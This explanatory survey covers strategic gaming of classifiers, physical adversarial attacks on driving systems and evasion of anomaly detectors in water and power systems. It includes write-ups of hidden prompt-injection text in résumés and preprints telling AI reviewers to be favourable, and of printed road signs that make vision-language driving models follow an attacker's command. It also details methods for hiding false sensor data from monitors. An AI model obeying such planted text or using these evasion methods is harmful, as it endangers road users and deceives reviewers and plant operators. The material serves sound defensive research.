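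Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features. An applicant who raises a feature from 65 to 75 then becomes as likely to succeed as someone who had 75 all along. They don't sort the features into causal and non-causal. For a single feature, they prove that the best cutoff is at least as high as it would be if applicants didn't respond to the classifier, and no higher than it would be if applicants only gamed it.

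For example, suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, with 12% at a score of 60, 50% at 70 and 88% at 80. Scores are evenly spread, and everyone is willing to gain up to ten points. The best cutoff is 70 if nobody responds, 80 if all the gains are fake, and about 78 if they are real. With real gains, a cutoff above 70 makes applicants improve further, while keeping it slightly below 80 admits some people who became good enough by improving.

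This approach is convenient, but it assumes an answer to the causal question that Miller, Milli and Hardt raised. If a school counted books in the home, the approach would predict that adding unread books makes a child a better pupil. Shrivastava and colleagues consider their assumption most suitable for features such as skills and substantive credentials.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

When applicants can only game a score, a designer usually responds by raising the cutoff. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues defined a rule's social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. At the school with a true standard of 70, where admission is worth 1 and each faked point costs 0.1, a cutoff of 70 imposes no burden. If true scores are spread evenly up to 100, the error-free cutoff of 80 forces a third of qualified applicants to fake an average of five points, so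 the burden is about 0.17. Milli and colleagues proved that when gaming can't improve outcomes, making a rule more accurate by accounting for gaming never lowers the burden.

The comparison can change when people are able to improve. Someone who games their way into a loan and then defaults may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. Góis and colleagues show that applicants can gain in the long run from a lender that anticipates their responses and encourages real improvement, even if they initially prefer a rule that is easier to game.

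The burden is also unequal if changing features costs some people more than others. Suppose faked points cost one group 0.1 each and a second, larger group 0.2, so the first can gain up to ten points and the second up to five. A cutoff of 80 excludes qualified members of the second group whose true scores are between 70 and 75. A cutoff of 75 admits them, but also admits unqualified members of the first group whose true scores are between 65 and 70. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) showed that such mistakes systematically favour the group with lower costs.

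They found that subsidising the second group can leave both groups worse off. In this example, without a subsidy, the school makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 75, because the second group is larger. If the school pays half the cost of the second group's faked points, everyone can fake up to ten points, so the school can raise the cutoff to 80 and make no mistakes. Nobody in either group gains from this change. A member of the second group with a true score of 74 used to pay 0.2 to get in and now pays 0.6, while someone with 78 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.2. Members of the first group between 70 and 80 also pay more, and those between 65 and 70 lose their places.

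Inaccurate scores can harm people even without gaming. Kenya's public health insurer uses machine learning to predict each household's income from questions about things like its roof and toilet, then charges a share of the predicted income. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) found that the system overcharges the poorest households and undercharges the richest. The investigation doesn't report gaming. But if the insurer raised its estimates because it expected households to hide possessions, poor families who answered honestly would pay even more.

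### Repeated retraining

Many companies deal with gaming by keeping a rule secret and retraining it as behaviour changes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this process, which they called performative prediction. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data that it produces itself, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining approaches a single stable rule if

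s < m/L.

Here s is how far the data move for each unit of change in the rule, m is how sharply the average loss curves upward around its minimum, and L is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most sL/m. If sL/m is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

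Even a stable rule may be a poor one. Suppose the school with the 70-point standard publishes a cutoff of 76, and everyone can fake ten points. Applicants with true scores between 66 and 76 all submit exactly 76, and 60% of them are qualified. In the school's data, refusing this group would cause more mistakes than accepting it, and no one has a submitted score between 66 and 76, so lowering the cutoff slightly would make no difference. Retraining gives the school no reason to change its rule. Yet a cutoff of 80 would make no mistakes. (A hard cutoff doesn't have the smooth loss that the convergence theorem requires, but the difference between a stable rule and the best one is the same.)

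Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which retraining never settles. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced that error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still switching between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to change. The robust rule, which took people's responses into account from the start, had an error of 6.86. The researchers designed this simulation to make manipulation very damaging. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, four rounds of retraining came close to the robust rule's performance, but further rounds made the results worse.

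Retraining more often isn't necessarily better either. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and applicants who gradually adopt whatever strategies have been working best. Lenders choose a low, medium or high cutoff. Unqualified applicants can fake their features with little effort or improve them with more, while qualified applicants can put effort into strengthening an application that was already good enough. In the basic model, lenders tend to become strict, which burdens qualified applicants. Faster retraining can also lead most unqualified applicants to game the rule instead of improving.

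Better detection of fake information reduced these problems in the model, as did recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could do to qualify. With recourse, the two populations could also go through cycles. When lenders relaxed their cutoffs, more applicants faked their features. The lenders then became stricter, and more applicants improved. The model has not been fitted to data from real lenders, so it can't be used to estimate what speed would be too fast in practice.

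### Hidden text in applications and papers

AI systems now screen documents as well as numerical features, and some people add text that the software reads but a human can't see. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI.

Researchers have done the same with scientific papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 preprints by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told AI systems to review the papers favourably. One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, said that hiding instructions to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct. Both counts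 include only detected cases, and neither shows how often hidden text changed a decision.

Adding hidden words is pure gaming because it improves neither the candidate's ability nor the paper. It also takes almost no effort, so a stricter cutoff is a poor defence. A better defence is to give the software only the text that a human reader would see.

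## Road signs and driving systems

In the image experiments described so far, the attacker changes pixel values directly and gives the result to the classifier. On a road, an attacker can change only the scene, for example by altering a sign. A car's camera then photographs the sign from changing distances and angles, in varying light. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. But they took the photographs from close by and almost head-on, so it remained unclear whether such attacks would work on a moving car.

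### Does movement make the attack harmless?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial examples are mostly not a concern for object detectors. They attacked YOLO, a detector that has to find the objects in a whole scene as well as label them, whereas a classifier receives an image of a single object. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

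Lu's group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. The group concluded that a car could deal with such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The printed signs were a weak test at the longer distance, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered ones too. Distance didn't always weaken the attack. When the team used the fast gradient sign method against a traffic sign classifier, the altered signs did worse at 1.5 metres, where YOLO detected 7% of them and 30% of the unaltered ones. More importantly, the researchers had computed each attack for a single photograph and made no allowance for movement. They left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

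### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, produced such patterns the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation, makes the viewing conditions part of the attack. Let t stand for one random combination of distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. If x is the original object and x′ the altered one, t(x′) is the image that the classifier receives under those conditions. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

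the average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

P is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class, and d is the visible difference between the altered and original objects under the same conditions. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping that difference small. Nobody can compute the average over every possible condition, so the attack samples new conditions at random at each step and follows the average gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used the same averaging to break defences that change images at random.

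The logarithm favours patterns that work consistently. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 99% from one distance but only 1% from two others, while a second gives it 60% from all three. The average logarithms are −3.07 and −0.51, so the attack selects the second.

To test the method on solid objects, the team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. Patterns generally need to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions.

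These results show that an adversarial pattern can survive a change of viewpoint. But the team knew the classifier's parameters, and each photograph showed one object, so the experiment was far from a test of a driving system.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar average to road signs. They used photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. This produced black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art. The final version, from 2018, reports how often two classifiers classified a stop sign with stickers as the speed limit sign the team had chosen.

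| Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames filmed from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained on German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from about 1.5 to 12 metres away. For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone on a car travelling at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. With error rates this high, the majority vote that Lu's group proposed would have classified the sign as a speed limit sign.

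However, Eykholt's group cropped each frame to the sign by hand, which a car can't do. When they cropped the images partly at random, the two classifiers chose the speed limit the group intended in only 70% and 60% of cases, although they still misread the sign in 90% and 100%. The group had also built both classifiers and knew their parameters.

Detectors at first seemed to withstand the stickers. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group tested the altered signs on leading detectors, which weren't fooled. But in December 2017, three of the four original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, misled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their attack also worked with physical objects, but it needed large perturbations.

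### From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

A driving system usually tracks objects across frames, so it can ignore a brief error. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but carefully designed adversarial examples can still succeed. A map may also record a permanent stop sign that the camera misses, though it won't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

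Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still detect cross traffic with its other sensors and brake. Missing the sign would break a traffic rule, which is dangerous, but a collision would require a further failure.

For these reasons, some researchers now judge an attack by what the whole vehicle does. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* classifies 21 such studies and traces how a changed input leads the whole system to fail.

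### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. To find out whether other cars had the same weakness, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025.

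Researchers placed altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove each car past at 5 mph. The alterations were meant to stop the car from recognising the sign. An attack succeeded if the sign didn't appear on the car's display when it should have, so the tests didn't measure whether a car would drive through a junction.

The team couldn't see inside the cars' software, so it computed the attacks on two substitute detectors, using Eykholt's method and two later ones. The two detectors, three methods and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 attacks, and the team tried each one three times. Two attacks, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded every time, and the other 28 never did.

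The overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original studies, the same three methods had averaged 51.6% when transferred to other academic models. Those earlier rates didn't predict which method would work on a car. The method with the highest earlier rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while Eykholt's method, at 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

Wang's group suggests that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the gap. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

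This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m short periods, each long enough for the car to recognise and remember the sign. If the attack works with probability f₁ in the first period, f₂ in the second and so on, its overall chances are

hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five periods, it hides a real sign 3% of the time, because it must work in all five, but gets the car to accept a fake sign 97% of the time, because it only has to work once. Averaged over frames, both attacks would appear 50% effective.

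Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to measurements on academic detectors. Eykholt's method hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for at an average rate of 56.8%, which the formula reduced to 6.6%. On six other detectors, the average rate for the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result for real cars.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs. Two attacks fooled the one with a memory for signs, while the other, which had no such memory, resisted all six. Some attacks must therefore have failed because they didn't transfer to the car's own network. The formulas also treat success in each period as independent. If the same sign in the same light tends to fool a car either throughout the approach or not at all, hiding the sign is easier than the first formula suggests.

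The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and about two seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, its chance of success under the formula is 5% at 5 mph and about 61% at 30 mph. Wang's group drove slowly for safety, and tried each attack only three times because the light would have changed during a longer experiment.

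No map listed the temporary signs, so maps didn't cause the failures. The team found no evidence in the tested brands' manuals or websites that sign recognition used anything except the camera. The team didn't test fake signs on the cars, but on academic detectors, the second formula gave one method's fake stop signs a 64.2% success rate after transfer, compared with 12.4% for the same method's attempts to hide real ones.

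### Stripes that change the apparent distance

An attacker can also interfere with a car's estimate of how far away an object is. This estimate is a number rather than a class, but the neural networks that produce it can be misled in similar ways. Many systems use a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the system calculates

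distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift.

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 10 pixels between the two images means the object is 12 metres away. The system finds the shift by looking for matching patches. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 30 pixels match just as well, which would put the object 6 or 4 metres away.

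The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September press release, describes tests of this weakness led by Sara Rampazzi. Her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind that vehicle estimated part of it to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, using simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site. The release gives no success rates.

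Ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker. The Florida team changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers this to training a model on more examples, because the ambiguity comes from how stereo vision works.

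Repetition alone isn't always enough to fool a system. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern had almost no effect, and the system estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead describes a computed texture that covers an object and makes it blend into the background. In tests with a full set of driving software, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

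A second camera doesn't necessarily correct the first one's errors. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. In the area affected by the scratch, the camera's depth reading was about 2 metres for a surface 21 metres away.

### Signs read as commands

Some experimental driving systems use models that combine vision and language. The model takes in images of the road, answers questions about them in words and then chooses an action. Such a model can read signs that its designers never listed as classes, which helps in unusual situations but also lets a stranger give it written instructions.

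*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a printed sign could make such a model choose an action the attacker wanted. The driving tests used DriveLM, a research system, with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL on the recorded street images used to design the signs. The next table shows how often the models chose the attacker's action in new street images and in tests with a small robot car.

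| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On new street images without a sign, InternVL already chose the attacker's action in a third of cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. According to Burbano's group, GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better. If that is right, better vision alone won't make newer models safer.

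The street images were recordings, so no car moved in response to the model's answers. The robot car tests used real printed signs under varied lighting, and an attack counted as successful if the model gave the command to proceed. In a separate simulation, the model's decisions controlled a drone making an emergency landing. Without a sign, the model always chose the safer of two roofs. With a sign on the hazardous roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. None of the experiments used a full-size car on a road.

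Stickers on a stop sign make a classifier misread a sign that people still recognise, whereas a CHAI sign contains words that people can read and that the model often reads correctly too. In one test with a robot car, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The model's error is to give a stranger's text the authority of an instruction. A limit on pixel changes doesn't address this error, and neither does a certificate based on such a limit.

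The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, but its colours could also determine whether an attack worked. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also succeeded, so bystanders may not understand the instructions on them.

A car has to follow some unexpected written instructions, such as a sign held by a road worker, so the model can't simply ignore all text. Authentication works for a closed group of trusted people, which a public street doesn't have. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that the system must judge whether an instruction suits the surroundings and the task. They suggest filters, safety training and provable defences, but didn't test any of them. Ismail considers the attack more a warning to carmakers than a danger to existing self-driving cars.

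### Malicious use on public roads

Neither these studies nor Ismail's report documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. Researchers carried out the successful attacks they describe. The lack of documented malicious attacks is weak evidence that no one has tried, because an altered sign can pass for ordinary graffiti and a driver may not notice that the car missed it. It is also easier for a vandal to remove or cover a stop sign, which requires no knowledge of the car's software and affects human drivers as well.

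## Power and water systems, and the rules for operators

Operators monitor a power grid or a waterworks through meters that send readings to a control room. An attacker who gets into the network can falsify some of those readings. But the readings have to agree with one another, because they all describe the same flows of water or electricity, and an attacker seldom controls every meter.

### Where the classifiers sit

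Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Learned classifiers are used there mainly to detect false sensor data, predict whether a grid will stay stable after a fault, and detect abnormal behaviour in a plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, gives examples at each level of a plant. Some modern controllers beside the machinery run small models that detect anomalies. One level up, models search the supervisory system's data for early signs of equipment trouble. Further from the machinery, models predict when parts will need maintenance or detect intruders on the company's network.

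The detectors that researchers have attacked typically take only a few dozen numbers as input at a time, compared with 3,072 for a small photograph, so high input dimension explains little of their vulnerability to attack.

### Hiding an attack on a water system

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that learn only from normal operation. This design is popular because examples of attacks are scarce, and collecting more could damage the plant. A neural network learns to reproduce each set of sensor readings it receives. If the readings are r₁, …, rₙ and the network's versions of them are v₁, …, vₙ, the error is

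((r₁ − v₁)² + … + (rₙ − vₙ)²) / n.

The network reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the network's reproduction error, averaged over several time steps, exceeds the 99.5th percentile of errors on normal training data.

The researchers used 43 sensor variables from a simulated water network and 82 from a real testbed in Singapore. In each case someone had already disturbed the physical process, and the simulated attacker tried to hide this by changing the reported readings. The first attacker used the simplest method, replaying old readings from normal operation. A second attacker knew the detector completely, and a third knew only what normal data looked like. The next table gives the share of attack readings that the detector flagged.

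| Sensors the attacker can change | No concealment | Replay | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker knows only normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, all | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Simulated network, one controller's | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Testbed, all | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Testbed, one controller's | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replay works almost perfectly if the attacker controls every reading. If the attacker controls only some, the old readings contradict the genuine ones, for instance when a pump appears to be off while a tank fills. In one series of tests on the simulated network, when the attacker controlled fewer than 40 of the 43 variables, replay caused more alarms than not hiding the attack at all. But the table includes a case in which replaying just one controller's readings helped the attacker. An attacker who knew how the detector worked needed far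 less access. On the testbed, changing the readings of four of the 82 sensors reduced detection from 68% to 12%.

Erba's group also ran the detector live on the testbed. It detected four of five disturbances when nobody hid them and none when the researchers altered the readings it received. In this test, they could change the readings from every sensor, and they simulated intercepting the data. During seven hours of normal operation, the detector raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes.

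Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't suit a detector trained without examples of attacks. They point out that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop this kind of attack on the plant's network, but would impair normal operation. Many devices in the field are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption.

### How spare measurements help the defender

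Suppose a water main carries 100 litres a second and splits into two pipes carrying 60 and 40, with a meter on each of the three. If an attacker makes the meter on the smaller pipe show 50, the two pipes appear to carry ten litres a second more than the main supplies. An attacker who falsifies two meters could make the flows add up, but the readings might then contradict the level of a tank downstream. Each measurement beyond the minimum needed to work out the flows gives the defender another check.

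Grid operators use the same principle in state estimation. They can't measure everything they need to know, so a program finds the state of the grid that best fits all the meters. If z is the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state and h(x̂) the readings that this state should produce, the remaining disagreement is

r = z − h(x̂).

A large r suggests a broken or falsified meter. A system with m measurements and n unknown quantities has m − n independent checks. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard 14-node test grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, which leaves 45 checks.

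The checks are known to miss false readings that exactly match what another possible state of the grid would produce, because r doesn't change. In Hoque's simulation, such readings shifted one estimated voltage angle by four degrees without triggering any of the standard tests. To do this, an attacker needs detailed, current knowledge of the grid and control of the right meters. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they made large, inconsistent changes. In the image attacks, by contrast, even a rough copy of the model usually helps.

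The team compared three detectors on the simulated grid. One used features of the network messages, one used the disagreement r, and one used both. The table shows the share of attacks each detected while flagging about 6% of normal cases.

| Detector uses | Disrupted messages | Carelessly changed values | Fully consistent false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network messages | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Disagreement between meters | 6% | 99% | 7% |
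| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A detection rate of 6% is no better than chance here. Improving the classifier won't help if its inputs contain no trace of the attack. The same limit appeared in recorded traffic from real control equipment, where a detector that used only message headers caught 98% of the attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a value, because the value isn't in the header.

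Data from normal operation can narrow the blind spot, because the 27 unknowns then vary in only about six independent directions. The way power flows through the grid seems to cause this, since the number hardly changed when demand at every node followed its own rhythm. Hoque's group learned the pattern from normal data and built a detector that looks for departures from it. On the 14-node grid, it caught every consistent attack in the main test, including slow ones that a detector of sudden changes mostly missed. On a 118-node grid, it caught 48% of the slowest attacks, while the other detector caught 14%. The demand data were artificial, and the researchers did not test an attacker who imitates the normal pattern across many nodes.

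### Learned detectors under physical limits

Physical laws forbid most perturbations, but they did not prevent evasion of a learned classifier in a test by Hoque and colleagues. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the 14-node grid, it scored 0.97 without evasion. Its score fell to 0.33 when the attacker searched for readings it would misclassify, although every reading had to obey the test's simplified power-flow equations.

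When some lines had no meters, the attack reduced the detector's success rate to 26% of false-data cases. Training the detector on such attacks raised the rate to 53% but lowered its F1 score when there was no evasion from 0.89 to 0.84.

Classifiers that judge grid stability are also vulnerable. After a short circuit, operators have very little time to find out whether voltages will recover. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, trained a network to predict this from 0.09 seconds of measurements on a simulated 39-node grid. The network was about 99.9% accurate on unaltered data, but gradient-based attacks with large enough perturbations made it wrong almost every time. After adversarial training, its accuracy averaged 95.4% across three kinds of attack.

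These figures probably exaggerate both the weakness and the recovery. Li's group changed voltage readings by 1% to 5% of the normal level but did not describe checking whether the altered readings fitted the grid's equations. According to a review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), requiring power balance, respecting power limits and checking for bad data can make learned security assessments more robust. The data were also unusually tidy. A generator of the kind used for images expanded 2,040 simulated cases to 10,000, and a clustering program labeled the 1,150 original cases that the researchers couldn't classify with confidence.

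### Simulations and real incidents

Even the results without an attacker can be too optimistic. Hoque's team had 1,529 half-second samples of paired network traffic and physical measurements. Their detector scored 0.96 when they split the samples randomly into training and test sets, but averaged 0.88 when they trained it on earlier samples and tested it on later ones. A random split puts near-copies of the test samples into the training set. Each type of attack also came from a separate recording, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the recording.

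Documented attacks on infrastructure provide little evidence about evasion of learned classifiers. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, sent false sensor readings to avoid detection, and digital intrusions caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. As Erba and colleagues and Hoque and colleagues describe them, none of these attacks required fooling a learned classifier. As with phishing and malware, attackers have simpler methods, and an intruder who can already operate the circuit breakers needs to fool a classifier only if the damage depends on staying hidden.

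An attack carried out with AI need not involve adversarial examples. An attacker may use a language model to find software flaws or write convincing emails, and the target may be a plant with no classifier. CISA and its partners expect such attacks to increase as more organisations deploy AI. An increase would give operators a reason to improve their general security, but it wouldn't show that criminals had begun to use adversarial examples. An intruder could also combine the two methods by using AI to reach the network that carries the detector's inputs, then altering those inputs to fool the detector.

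### Why a few more false alarms matter

Attacks on plants are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector checks a plant every two minutes, or 262,800 times a year, and the plant suffers one concealed attack lasting an hour. Only 30 of those checks fall during the attack. An ordinary detector flags 30% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A robust replacement flags 90% but wrongly flags 1.1%.

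| | Ordinary detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms a year | 9 | 27 |
| False alarms a year | 263 | 2,890 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The robust detector detects the attack three times as often, and its false-alarm rate is only one percentage point higher, but that increase gives staff eight false alarms a day instead of five a week. If each takes 15 minutes to check, the work grows from 66 hours a year to more than 720. Operators who find nothing in 99 of every 100 checks may stop checking carefully, which would make the extra detections worthless.

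If b is the share of periods with an attack, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

br / (br + (1 − b)f).

When b is tiny, this value depends mainly on r/f. A detector that catches three times as many attacks can therefore have about three times the false alarm rate, or 0.3% in this example, and keep the value about the same.

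Published detectors are often far from such rates. The header-based detector in Hoque's study had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, and the researchers warn that this could cause alarm fatigue. Their detector with randomised smoothing wrongly flagged 9.1% of normal half-second samples, which in continuous use would be one false alarm every five or six seconds. The researchers treat this as a drawback of smoothing, but the unsmoothed detector had a similar rate when the data were split differently.

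A designer can combine classifications before raising an alarm, as Erba's detector does by averaging over several readings. This reduces isolated false alarms but delays detection.

### Official advice on defences

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up reasonably well. It also notes that they reduce accuracy and require more computation, and treats the conflict between robustness and accuracy as an open problem.

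Some drawbacks of certified defenses are smaller in a plant than in image classification. Smoothing loses a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs, when it has to cover a small change to every input. That factor is about 388 for a full-size photograph and about six for a detector with 34 inputs. Formal verification is also more practical for small networks. But both methods usually certify robustness to small changes, whereas an intruder who controls four sensors may change their readings by a large amount. A useful certificate for a plant would have to cover large changes to a limited number of sensors and take the physical equations into account.

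The nine agencies published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. Most of it concerns the system around the model. The NSA (2025), one of the nine, advises operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They also want people involved in critical decisions, and consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions.

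The agencies recommend that operators begin testing on equipment built for that purpose. Operators should run simple tests first, then more realistic ones that include actual control hardware, and only then test in the working plant. The agencies also tell operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI system when it fails, add its failures to existing safety and incident procedures, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Finally, they ask operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the base rate of real events.

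The guidance covers evasion under the name "adversarial inputs". It recommends that operators include attacks such as these and data poisoning in their threat models, and that they watch for attempts at manipulation. An example about predictive maintenance also suggests regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. But the section on testing has no adversarial test, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, which is a significant gap because ordinary tests can miss adversarial examples.

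Failsafes are still a sensible priority, since they can limit the damage from any error, including one that no researcher has anticipated. But if an attacker has made the readings look normal, a failsafe triggered by those same readings won't start. The agencies advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear, which can help catch such attacks as well as ordinary faults. Operators also need to consider that an attacker might provoke false alarms to force an unnecessary shutdown.

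### The robustness duty in EU law

The European Union has gone further and made robustness a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the law calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

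Whether a plant's classifier is high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the general definition of a safety component includes systems intended to perform a safety function and systems whose failure would endanger people or property. Another summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, explains that human supervision doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category.

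The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. They also state that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A classifier that decides whether to disconnect customers to prevent a voltage collapse could therefore be high-risk, while one sold only to detect intruders probably isn't. As a result, many of the detectors that researchers have tried to evade would fall outside the Act's duty to resist evasion. A detector intended to find equipment faults as well as attacks is harder to categorize, because its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. Other EU law, such as the NIS2 Directive, still gives operators general cybersecurity duties.

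The duty was to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by separate safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed a delay, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said standards and guidelines should be ready before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

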